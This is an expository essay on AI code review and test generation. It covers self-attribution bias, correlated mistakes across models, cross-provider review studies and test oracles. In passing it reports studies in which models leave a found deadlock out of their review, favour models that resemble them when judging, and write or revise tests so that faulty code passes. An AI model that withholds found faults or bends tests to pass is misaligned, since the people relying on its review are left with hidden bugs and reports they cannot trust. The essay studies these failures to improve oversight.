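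Models barely recognise their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models one short Python solution at a time and asked whether they had written it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own solutions a model claims and the share of others' solutions it disclaims, ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never claimed any of the solutions.

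The researchers found one clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while two other judges, including DeepSeek-V3, chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared after the researchers removed comments, documentation and type annotations and gave the local variables neutral names. Haiku apparently chose its own code more often because that code was documented. A team comparing two versions of a function can easily strip such features first.

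A preference for a certain style cannot explain self-attribution bias, because the code stays the same and only its position in the conversation changes. The bias is strongest for code the model really wrote, which is puzzling because models are poor at recognising their own code when asked. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier that could often identify the author even after the cleaning, so the code still contains signs of who wrote it. One speculative explanation is that the model responds to these signs but cannot use them to answer whether it wrote the code.

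*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether a model resists corrections to its own work. A model wrote a draft that broke a checkable requirement, such as writing entirely in capital letters or including a certain word. A program confirmed that the draft broke the requirement and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking anything else. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a fresh one.

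Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference is too small to distinguish from zero with this sample, and it is in the opposite direction from what self-preference would produce. Of the 39 reasons the author models gave for rejecting edits, 38 were that the edit was inadequate or spoiled something else, such as a limerick's rhyme, and one was simply a preference for the original.

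Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. The authoring models' rejection rates were all near 15%, but the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on which model families were used. The overall gap therefore partly reflects how strict the fresh models were. The researchers also say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 percentage points.

Their result does not contradict Khullar's, because accepting a fix is an easier test of a model's impartiality than judging code. To judge `split_bill`, a model has to think of a total that does not divide evenly. If it is choosing between the original and the repaired version, it can compare them, though it may be swayed by which has more comments. If it is asked to accept the repair, it already has someone else's diagnosis and only has to decide whether to agree. Every edit in the main experiment was also good,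 so a model that accepted anything would have scored perfectly.

This suggests that teams should search for faults and decide on approval in a fresh context, where the model won't see the code as its own and judge it leniently. They can then return any demonstrated fault to the author's conversation for repair, since there is little evidence that the author model will refuse to fix it.

### What the fresh reviewer does not know

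The conversation history also contains information a reviewer needs. Suppose the user had decided halfway through that whoever booked the table should pay all the leftover cents. For 200 cents and three diners, the correct shares would then be 68, 66 and 66. A fresh reviewer with the old specification would report a violation because one share is two cents larger than the others. A reviewer in the author's conversation would see that the user wanted this.

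A written specification restores this knowledge if somebody keeps it up to date. For the changed function, two lines are enough:

```text
The first diner booked the table and pays all the leftover cents.
All other diners pay equal shares, rounded down to whole cents.
```

These lines record what the user decided. The author model's summary of the conversation might also include its reasons for believing that the code is right, for example that rounding is harmless because most bills divide evenly. Passing those reasons on would give the fresh reviewer the mistake it is supposed to catch. Comments in the code can do the same, so a comment such as "the shares always add up" should be removed or presented to the reviewer as a claim to check.

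Song's data don't clearly show how much the original request helps. In a fresh context, Claude's F1 on code was higher without the request (40.7%) than with it (34.1%), while GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, scored higher with the request (37.2%) than without it (29.8%). Each figure is based on only ten pieces of code, and Song did not test either difference for statistical significance. The pieces were also familiar exercises, such as a cache or a log file parser, whose purpose a model can guess from the code. The request probably matters more when code must follow a rule specific to one company.

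Some tools already withhold the conversation history from reviewers while giving them access to written rules. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system at the company GA technologies, which runs inside the developer's coding agent but starts its reviewers without the conversation history. One reviewer works from the code alone, and another can consult outside sources. A third sees a short description of when each of the repository's written rules applies, then opens the rules that seem relevant. This third reviewer can therefore see decisions the team has written down as rules, but not those that exist only in the chat.

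Withholding too much context, however, can leave the model unable to check a comment. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) has the reviewing model check its own comments in a second pass, where it sees less than it did in the first. This is meant to keep it from simply confirming its earlier conclusions. But if a comment depends on another file, the second pass cannot verify what that file contains. For `split_bill`, the model could not confirm from the function alone a warning that the payment page expects the shares in a certain order.

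Khullar and colleagues mention the compromise of copying the whole transcript into a new context along with the code. The reviewer would then have the user's decisions, and the code would no longer appear in one of the reviewer's own turns. But the reviewer would also have all the author's arguments. Song's experiment did not include this arrangement, so it is unknown whether those arguments persuade a reviewer that did not write them. The reviewer would also have much more text to process. Song puts a typical working conversation at more than 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, against about 5,000 for a review of the artifact alone.

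## Whether a second model finds what the first one missed

A fresh context changes how the code is presented, but if the reviewer is the model that wrote the code, it still has the same gaps in its knowledge. People often suggest getting a second opinion from a model from a different AI developer. How much that adds depends on how often the two models miss the same faults.

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 40% of the faults in a program. If their misses are independent, so that knowing what one missed doesn't help to predict what the other missed, both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. Together they find 84%. If they always miss the same faults, they still miss 40% between them and the second review adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. When each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, and c is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

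m² + c·m(1 − m)

With c at 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%, of the faults, so the pair finds 72%. The second reviewer misses 40% of all faults but 70% of those the first reviewer missed.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose half the faults are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall. If chance alone decides which faults of each kind a reviewer misses, both miss 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones. That is 25% of all faults, which gives a correlation of about 0.38. So when two models miss the same bug, they may share a blind spot, or the bug may be hard for everybody.

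### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method assumes that programs written independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

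Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program in Pascal, without communicating with each other. The program takes a set of radar points and determines whether to authorise a missile launch. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the main trial, which used a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual programs as extremely reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (quoted by Jack Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, on his blog).

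Coding agents now make the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

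Most of the errors came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The faulty check is right often enough to pass 200 tests, and it appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

Switching to a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems (87 of 158).

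Majority voting still reduced failures. The average fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs were flawless on these inputs, and any two of them would outvote a faulty third. Groups with at least two flawless programs make up 10,296 of the 11,844, so only a minority avoided failure because their faulty programs failed on different inputs.

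*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated attempts by one model with attempts by different models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems, and the researchers calculated how much a majority vote improved on a single solution. Voting among three solutions by the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, compared with 44% for three solutions by a mixture of models. With five solutions, the figures were 24% and 44%.

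Mixing models helped for all twelve of them. Changing the prompt barely helped, even when one of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution. However, no mixture beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 97%, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. A team with one strong model and one weak one could do worse by giving both a vote than by using only the strong one.

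In a vote of three, two programs have to be right, whereas a single reviewer can catch a fault if somebody then confirms it. So a second reviewer can be useful even when a second program would not be. But these experiments suggest that models from different developers make some of the same mistakes when writing code, and a reviewer that would have made the same mistake may miss it.

### How alike models' mistakes are

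Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to measure how similar models' mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced one such measure, CAPA, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It takes how often two models agree, subtracts how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, and divides the difference by its largest possible value.

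If the two reviewers above were independent, both would catch a fault 36% of the time and both would miss it 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 76%. CAPA is then (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. For two equally good reviewers who either catch a fault or miss it, CAPA equals c in the formula. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

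Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This limits the benefit of combining the best models, because although they make fewer mistakes, their remaining mistakes overlap more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models, on questions with three wrong options, the average was 60%, where guessing would give 33%. Across 349 models, on questions that mostly had nine wrong options, it was 42%, where guessing would give 13%. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed more often by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in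 the second. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore does little to ensure different mistakes. One such pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Both groups also studied models that judge other models' answers, which is closer to review. Kim and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess free-text answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after correcting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

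I wouldn't apply any of these numbers to code review. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and answering an exam question is a different task from searching a pull request for a fault that may not exist. Kim and colleagues' 60% also can't be used as c in the formula, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

### Claude and Codex on each other's code

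There are two kinds of overlap to measure in code review. A reviewer may miss the faults that the model that wrote the code tends to introduce, which matters when a team is choosing a model to do its only review. Two reviewers may also miss the same faults, which matters when the team is considering paying for a second one.

Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, studied the first kind at Greptile, a code review company. He collected 500 pull requests written by Claude Code and 500 written by Codex, with about 1,500 comments that described verified bugs. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each reviewed every pull request three times. A language model matched their comments to the known bugs, and Caridad averaged the recall of serious bugs over the three runs.

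| Author of the pull requests | Recall of Opus 4.7 | Recall of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

Each model reviewed the other's code better than the other model did. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-5.5 is the better reviewer, because it would then have won in both rows. Averaged over the two rows, the models are nearly equal, at 56.9% for Opus and 56.3% for GPT-5.5, but they scored 2.6 points higher when reviewing each other's code than when reviewing their own.

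But the gaps are small, and Caridad gives no margins of error. If the 1,500 comments were split evenly between the two sets and all described serious bugs, the leads would be about 15 and 24 bugs. The actual numbers may be smaller, because he counted only serious bugs. He also reports recall without precision. Greptile has an interest in the result, because it used the finding to build its Model Inversion feature, which sends each pull request to a model that didn't write it.

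Caridad's explanation is that models introduce the kinds of bugs they tend not to check for, and miss them in review for the same reason. Missing behaviour made up 35% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 caught more of it than Opus did (69% against 63%). Codex's code had more errors of intent, where the code does something other than what its author meant, and Opus caught more of those (40% against 34%). By my count, six of his eight categories fit this pattern. The two exceptions are broken builds and mismatched interfaces. Both were more common in Codex's code, but GPT-5.5 also caught them more often. These categories are small, so the explanation is plausible, but eight categories are too few to establish it.

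The study's most useful finding may be that a reviewer can find a bug and not report it, which Caridad saw in the models' reasoning. In one review, GPT-5.5 found that simultaneous database writes could deadlock, each waiting forever for a lock the other held. It listed the deadlock as one of two key issues but posted only the other, less urgent one. With extra guidance, it posted both. Caridad blames the wording of OpenAI's review prompt, which pushes the model to report only what the author would want to fix.

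This was apparently common. At first GPT-5.5 posted one or two comments per review, while Opus posted seven or eight, and GPT-5.5's recall was very low until Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments. He doesn't say which instructions produced the figures in the table, but 62% is hard to reconcile with "very low recall", so the figures probably reflect some of this tuning. If one sentence in the prompt can change recall that much, a lead of two or three points could easily depend on the prompt too. It also means a second model can appear to find a new bug when the first model had already found it but left it out of its review.

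### Eighteen reviews at one organisation

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) provides evidence on the second kind of overlap. For two months, a software team had several models review its code independently, and a person then reconciled their findings. Stone analysed 18 of these cases, with 154 confirmed issues. Each case used two to four models, out of eight model versions from five providers.

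No model found more than 64% of the confirmed issues in the code it reviewed, and 87 of the 154 confirmed issues (56%) were each found by only one model version. When two models from different providers reviewed the same code, they typically shared about 37% of their combined confirmed findings. Stone concludes that one model's review is incomplete and that a team should use two or three providers.

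The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second is harder to support with these data. The answer key consists almost entirely of faults the models found, so it leaves out any fault that every reviewer missed. If only two models reviewed a piece of code, the share of listed faults that both missed has to be close to zero, however correlated their misses were.

The low overlap also doesn't show whether the reviewers' misses are independent. Two independent reviewers who each catch 54% of all faults would share 37% of their combined findings. Two reviewers who each catch only 30%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.34, would share the same percentage. To tell these cases apart, one needs to know how many faults the code contains, which planting faults makes possible.

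Stone also estimates that, on average, one provider found 33.6% of the 154 issues and two together found 57.1%, which Stone calls the largest gain from adding a provider. But these percentages count an issue as missed even if the provider never reviewed the code it was in. Kimi k2.6, for instance, found 47 of the 100 issues in the code it reviewed, but its rate is calculated as 47 of 154, or 31%. Part of the gain from a second provider therefore comes from reviewing more of the code.

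A Claude model helped draft the answer keys, and Claude models were among the reviewers, so Stone refuses to rank the models beyond saying that Gemini 3.1, which found 15%, was the weakest. The team also never ran the same model twice on the same code, so he couldn't measure how much repeating a review would have added.

In some of the cases, an Opus model reviewed Opus-written code in a separate session. It missed faults that other providers' models caught, as one would expect if the two shared a blind spot. But it also caught what Stone considers the most consequential defects that the rest of the panel missed. Those defects would have gone unnoticed under a rule that the author model should never review its own code.

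### What comment counts can't show

Public data on GitHub cover far more reviews, but they show which products reviewed the code, not whether a second model found what the first one missed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 had been reviewed by at least one AI product. The product that wrote the code had reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product had reviewed 45,269, with some pull requests in both groups. Copilot accounts for much of the same-product review, having reviewed about 96% of its own pull requests that got an AI review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) similarly reports that Copilot's reviewer produced 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests, and raises the concern that a reviewer from the same provider may overlook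 errors outside its assumptions.

The comment counts seem to contradict that concern. Copilot's reviewer left an average of 2.35 comments on Copilot's pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Two other coding agents, Devin and Amazon Q, also left about 65% more comments on their own product's work, while Codex commented about equally on both groups. This could suggest that the reviewers are harsher on code from their own product.

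But the number of comments doesn't show whether they are right. Five comments might describe five bugs, or one bug and four matters of taste, and if the code is sound, a review with no comments is correct. The pull requests also differed in size, language and project, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with very many comments. For these reasons, they make no claim about the quality of the reviews.

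They also distinguish products from models. Two products can run the same model, and one product can run several, so a review by a different product may still come from the model that wrote the code. A team that wants a different model has to check which one its review tool uses. It can be just as hard to tell who wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not accept a branch name such as `codex/` as sufficient evidence of the author, because users can choose any name, whereas Caridad's study used such names as one of its signals.

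### Three reasons for a gain

When a team adds a review by model B to its existing review by model A and finds more bugs, the reason may be that the two models miss different bugs. B may also be the better reviewer, in which case the team could drop A. Or it may be that any second review would have found more bugs, even another one by A, because a model doesn't report the same faults every time. In Song's data from the previous section, two fresh reviews of the same work by the same model shared only 52% of their findings.

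To separate these explanations, the team needs to run each model alone, each model twice, and the two together, on the same code with a known set of faults. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reviews | Faults found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A once | 50 |
| B once | 60 |
| A twice | 60 |
| B twice | 70 |
| A and B | 72 |

Adding B finds 22 more faults than running A once, but a second run of A would have found ten more. Running B twice finds 70, so a team that can use either model gains only two faults by mixing them. The models do miss different faults here, since the mixed pair finds seven more than the average of the two repeated pairs, but most of the gain from adding B comes from B's strength and from the extra attempt.

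The most important control is a comparison with repeated runs of the same model at equal total cost. If B costs three times as much per review as A, then A and B together should be compared with four runs of A. The comparison should also hold the number of findings or false alarms fixed, because comments take time to read and a reviewer that posts eight has more chances to hit a real bug than one that posts two. Every review should start in a fresh context, because otherwise the second model may do better only because it lacks the first one's self-attribution bias.

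Repeated runs can also show whether a model missed a fault by chance or has a blind spot for it. If A misses the fault in all ten runs and B catches it in nine of ten, A probably has a blind spot that B doesn't share. If each model catches it in about half of its runs, running A again would help about as much as running B. If neither ever catches it, another model of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the team would do better to improve the specification or run the code.

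None of the three code review studies compares two different models with two runs of one model. The closest evidence comes from Nogueira and colleagues, who found that in writing code, mixed groups realised more of the possible gain than groups from a single model. Overlap was also lower between providers in Stone's data (37%) than between repeated runs in Song's (52%), but Song's figure includes false alarms, and the two studies used different models, instructions and code. On this evidence, I expect a different model to add somewhat more than a second run of the same one, if it is about as good a reviewer.

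Caridad could check this without running any new reviews, because both models have already reviewed each of his pull requests three times. He could pair two GPT-5.5 reviews, two Opus reviews, and one review from each model, then score each pair's combined findings against the same list of bugs. He would also have to count false alarms, since Opus tends to report more findings.

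## Deciding what the code ought to do

More reviewers and more runs turn up more suspected bugs, but deciding which are real still requires a test oracle, a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), call the difficulty of telling them apart the test oracle problem. By 2015, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades but had paid much less attention to checking the outputs.

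Barr and colleagues compare every real oracle with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound one misses bugs. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete one raises false alarms. The rule "the shares add up to the total" is complete but unsound, because it accepts every correct split of 100 cents but also accepts the incorrect split 100, 0, 0. Requiring exactly 34, 33, 33 is sound but incomplete, because it rejects 33, 34, 33, which the specification allows.

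### A test that protects the bug

A tester that can see the code may take its expected results from there. It can work out that 100 divided by 3 rounds to 33, and write:

```python
def test_uneven_bill():
    assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

This test passes on the broken function and looks like evidence that the function handles uneven bills correctly. When somebody repairs the function, it returns 34, 33, 33 and the test fails. A developer then has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong, and a coding agent told to keep all tests passing might undo the repair.

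Older test generators, such as EvoSuite for Java, do the same thing by design. They record what a program does so that a test will fail if its behaviour later changes. That is useful if the program is correct, but such a test can't reveal a fault that already existed when the generator ran. Language models could avoid this because they can read a description of what the program is for, but most tools also show them the program. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 approaches to generating oracles with language models, and 75% of them include the code under test in the prompt.

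### Partial oracles for the restaurant bill

Without a complete list of right answers, a tester can use a partial oracle, a check that catches some wrong outputs or determines whether the output is right for some inputs.

The easiest oracle to use is a crash. A program that stops with an unexpected exception has usually gone wrong, and a tester can see this without knowing what the output should have been. For example, `split_bill(100, 0)` raises an exception because it divides by zero. But a crash oracle misses the missing cent, because the function returns 33, 33, 33 without raising an exception. It also misses some nonsensical inputs. For −1 diners, the function multiplies a list by a negative number, which in Python gives an empty list, so the whole bill is dropped.

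Properties such as "the shares add up to the total" catch the missing cent, but a wrong function may satisfy every property on the list. A function that returns `[100]` for a bill of 100 cents and three diners passes both conditions in the original specification, because its single share equals the total and there is no other share to differ from. The requirement of one share per diner was only implicit in the specification, so the tester has to add it as a third property.

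A second implementation can be slower than the first, as long as it is easier to get right:

```python
def split_slowly(total_cents, n):
    shares = [0] * n
    for cent in range(total_cents):
        shares[cent % n] += 1
    return shares
```

This version deals out the cents one at a time around the table. A tester can run both functions on thousands of bills and compare the sorted shares, since the order doesn't matter. The comparison finds any bill where the functions differ but misses mistakes they share, which the N-version experiments showed can happen even when different models write them. Suppose the second version had also rounded every share to the nearest cent, but always rounded halves up. Both would return 33, 33, 33 for (100, 3), but if a hundred diners split a bill of 50 cents, the first would charge nobody and the second would charge everyone a cent. Both results are wrong,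 so a tester that used either function as the reference would change the other to match a wrong answer.

Metamorphic testing checks whether the results of different runs relate to each other as they should, so it needs neither a second program nor a known answer. For example, if the bill grows by one cent, the sum of the shares should also grow by one cent. The broken function violates this relation because it returns 33, 33, 33 for both 99 and 100 cents. A different relation would miss the fault. If the bill grows by one cent per diner, each share should grow by one cent, and the broken function satisfies this relation when it returns 33, 33, 33 for 100 cents and 34, 34, 34 for 103. Both totals are one cent short, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

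Finally, a tester can work out expected values from the specification before seeing the code. For (100, 3), that gives one share of 34 and two of 33, in any order. This catches the bug directly, and it also works for software that has no convenient properties to check. The method fails if the tester misreads the specification, gets the arithmetic wrong, or demands a detail that the specification leaves open.

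### A dinner with no diners

The exception from `split_bill(100, 0)` may not be a bug. With no diners, the only possible list of shares is empty, and an empty list adds up to zero, not 100. So no output can meet the specification, which doesn't define what the function should do in that case.

A team could keep the division error, replace it with a clearer one, or return an empty list and let the calling program handle the unpaid bill. Each choice makes a different test correct. A tester that writes a test requiring a clearer error is choosing the product's behaviour and reporting the alternatives as defects. It is more useful to ask whoever owns the specification which behaviour they want. The structured prompt for `split_bill` had already settled this by limiting n to 1 or more, which makes the caller responsible for never passing zero.

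The answer can matter even for an empty bill. An empty list meets both of the original conditions for (0, 0), so the exception violates that specification. Once the team adds the rule that n must be at least 1, the exception no longer violates the specification.

### Tests written with the faulty code in view

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code harms a tester. They had five models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve problems from three collections of Python tasks, and kept solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs. To avoid easy cases, they dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests in fresh conversations from the task description, the faulty code, or both. The researchers counted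 a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on the reference solution.

For every model, tests written from the description alone detected more faults than tests written from the description and code together, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Adding the description to the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 points over the code alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model. The models seem to have based their tests mostly on the code once it was in the prompt.

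Konstantinou and colleagues also tried a common workflow, in which the user asks a model for code and then for tests in the same conversation. When the conversation included the faulty solution as the model's earlier reply, the tests detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Several prompting techniques, such as reasoning step by step or checking the tests afterwards, did not close the gap for models that saw the code.

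The models that saw the code apparently chose good inputs but expected the wrong outputs. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code, yet they detected it more often. The number of tests doesn't explain this difference, and neither does the share of lines they ran, which was similar with and without the code. However, faulty code can also make the inputs worse. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests covered 86.5% of lines when models worked from a description and incorrect code, and 96.8% when the code was correct.

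At a detection rate of 25%, three in four of these faults escaped. The measure also leaves out false alarms. If one test correctly exposes the fault and five others fail because their expected values are wrong, the fault counts as detected, but a developer has six failures to investigate. The tasks were also small, and they came with full descriptions. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions in one collection vaguer, tests based on them still beat tests based on the full description plus code by 11 to 14 points.

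The names in a program can also indicate its purpose. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested older models on code from 24 Java repositories and found that their oracles mostly captured what the code did and often missed what it should do. The models did up to 15.4% better when the tests used names chosen by developers than when they used names generated by EvoSuite. A model that sees a function called `split_bill` has some reason to expect the shares to add up to the bill, whereas if the function were called `f`, the model would have to infer this from the arithmetic alone.

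### How long such tests last

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, looked for tests that protect bugs in real projects. They took 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and planted small faults in the code around each change. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. For each fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and had it write a test without telling it that there was a fault.

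| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests that protect the bug, shown in the first row, outnumber the tests that reveal it by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. But the procedure favored that result, because the model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, as existing tools do. A test that revealed the fault appears in the table only if the model failed to make it pass, and an ordinary tool would have thrown it away. The figures therefore describe what happens when a tool treats the code as correct, and are weak evidence of what the model would have written if nobody had asked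 for a passing test.

Between 37% and 57% of the tests that protected a fault expected an exception. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. A tester that has to make its tests pass can treat even a crash, supposedly the easiest failure to recognise, as expected behaviour.

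Charoosaei and colleagues then followed these tests through later pull requests, planting the same fault again in each new version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the rest dropped out because somebody had rewritten the code that contained the fault. This isn't very surprising, since a test doesn't change unless someone edits it. More worryingly, the tests that the projects' developers wrote caught 36% of the faults in SciPy at some later point, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. For most of these faults, the only test checking the behaviour would have been a generated one, which would have passed on the faulty code.

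### Ten strings and a count of nine

The evidence so far suggests that models copy the code they see, but Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They took Java and Python programs from a public collection of programming exercises and kept those for which a model could write a full set of passing tests. They then changed each program's behaviour slightly, for instance by making a loop stop one step early or replacing a plus with a minus. In a new conversation, they gave the model only the changed program and asked it to write tests. The study covered 22,374 program variants across eight models and all kinds of changes.

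About a fifth (23,977) of the 119,163 tests for programs with altered behaviour failed. Of these, 99% ran the changed code and passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that conversation. In one example, the original program reads a list of strings and counts the distinct ones, and the changed version ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected 10, but the changed program printed 9.

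Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models matched the code to familiar programs from their training and overlooked the change. This is a fault when the instructions ask for tests of the code as it stands, as they did here. But if a programmer had shortened the loop by accident, the same test would have caught the bug. The program doesn't show whether skipping the last string is a mistake or a new requirement. The researchers stipulated that it was a requirement, but a quality assurance engineer who hadn't been told this would probably have written the same test as GPT-5.2.

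The 99% applies only to failing tests. Most tests passed on the changed programs, either because the model had followed the change or because the test didn't depend on it. The average pass rate also fell from 100% to 79% after edits that didn't change the program's behaviour, such as adding an empty `else` branch. Some of that fall is probably due to selection, because the researchers kept only programs on which the model's first attempt was perfect, and a second attempt would often be worse even on unchanged code.

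How the experiments handled failing tests may explain why Haroon's models kept to the original behaviour and Charoosaei's followed the faulty code. Haroon and colleagues let the models repair only tests that didn't compile, so a test could still expect 10 when the program printed 9. In Charoosaei's procedure, the model would have seen the failure and probably changed the 10 to a 9. This can't be the whole explanation, because Konstantinou and colleagues also allowed repairs only for compilation errors, and seeing the code still led to worse results. But the faults in their experiment were mistakes that models had made, which may look more plausible to a model than a mechanical change to a well-known exercise. None of the three experiments varied both the kind of fault and the treatment of failing tests.

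Both explanations support the same precautions. A tester can work from the specification and the function's signature (its name and arguments) without seeing the body. When one of its tests fails, the tester should report the failure and change the expected value only if it can cite the part of the specification it misread.

### Finding properties in other people's code

Most existing software has no written specification. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues at Anthropic and Northeastern University, describes an agent that tried to infer one from existing packages. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.1, read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties the code should satisfy, and wrote tests for them using Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs and checks a property on each. When a test failed, the agent had to consider whether the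 test itself was wrong before reporting a bug.

The instructions limited the agent to properties that the code "is explicitly claiming to have", judging by its documentation, its comments or the way other code used it. They also suggested patterns to look for, including several of the partial oracles above. For example, encoding a value and then decoding it should return the original, and a fast implementation should agree with a simple one. A few of the suggested properties are weak. One is that a sorted list has the same set of elements as the original, which is true even if the sorting function deletes duplicates.

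The agent tested 100 packages, divided into 933 modules, and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% figure is 42% to 70%. Claude also scored every report against a rubric, and 18 of the 21 reports with the highest possible score were valid.

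One of the bugs made a NumPy function sometimes return negative numbers when drawing at random from a distribution that has no negative values. Another was in an Amazon package, where a function that was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The maintainers of both packages merged fixes.

The agent had more trouble working out what code was meant to do. It reported that a function for calculating Easter in the package `dateutil` sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. In the package `requests`, the agent found that a class called `LookupDict` didn't behave like a dictionary, despite its name and the fact that it is a subclass of `dict`. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never supposed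 to. In both cases, the agent's expectation was a reasonable inference from the available evidence, and a failing input could not have shown that the expectation was wrong.

People can find this hard too. When the two researchers judged the 50 reports, their agreement score before they discussed their disagreements was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither was an expert on most of the packages, so the 56% is also based on fallible judgments.

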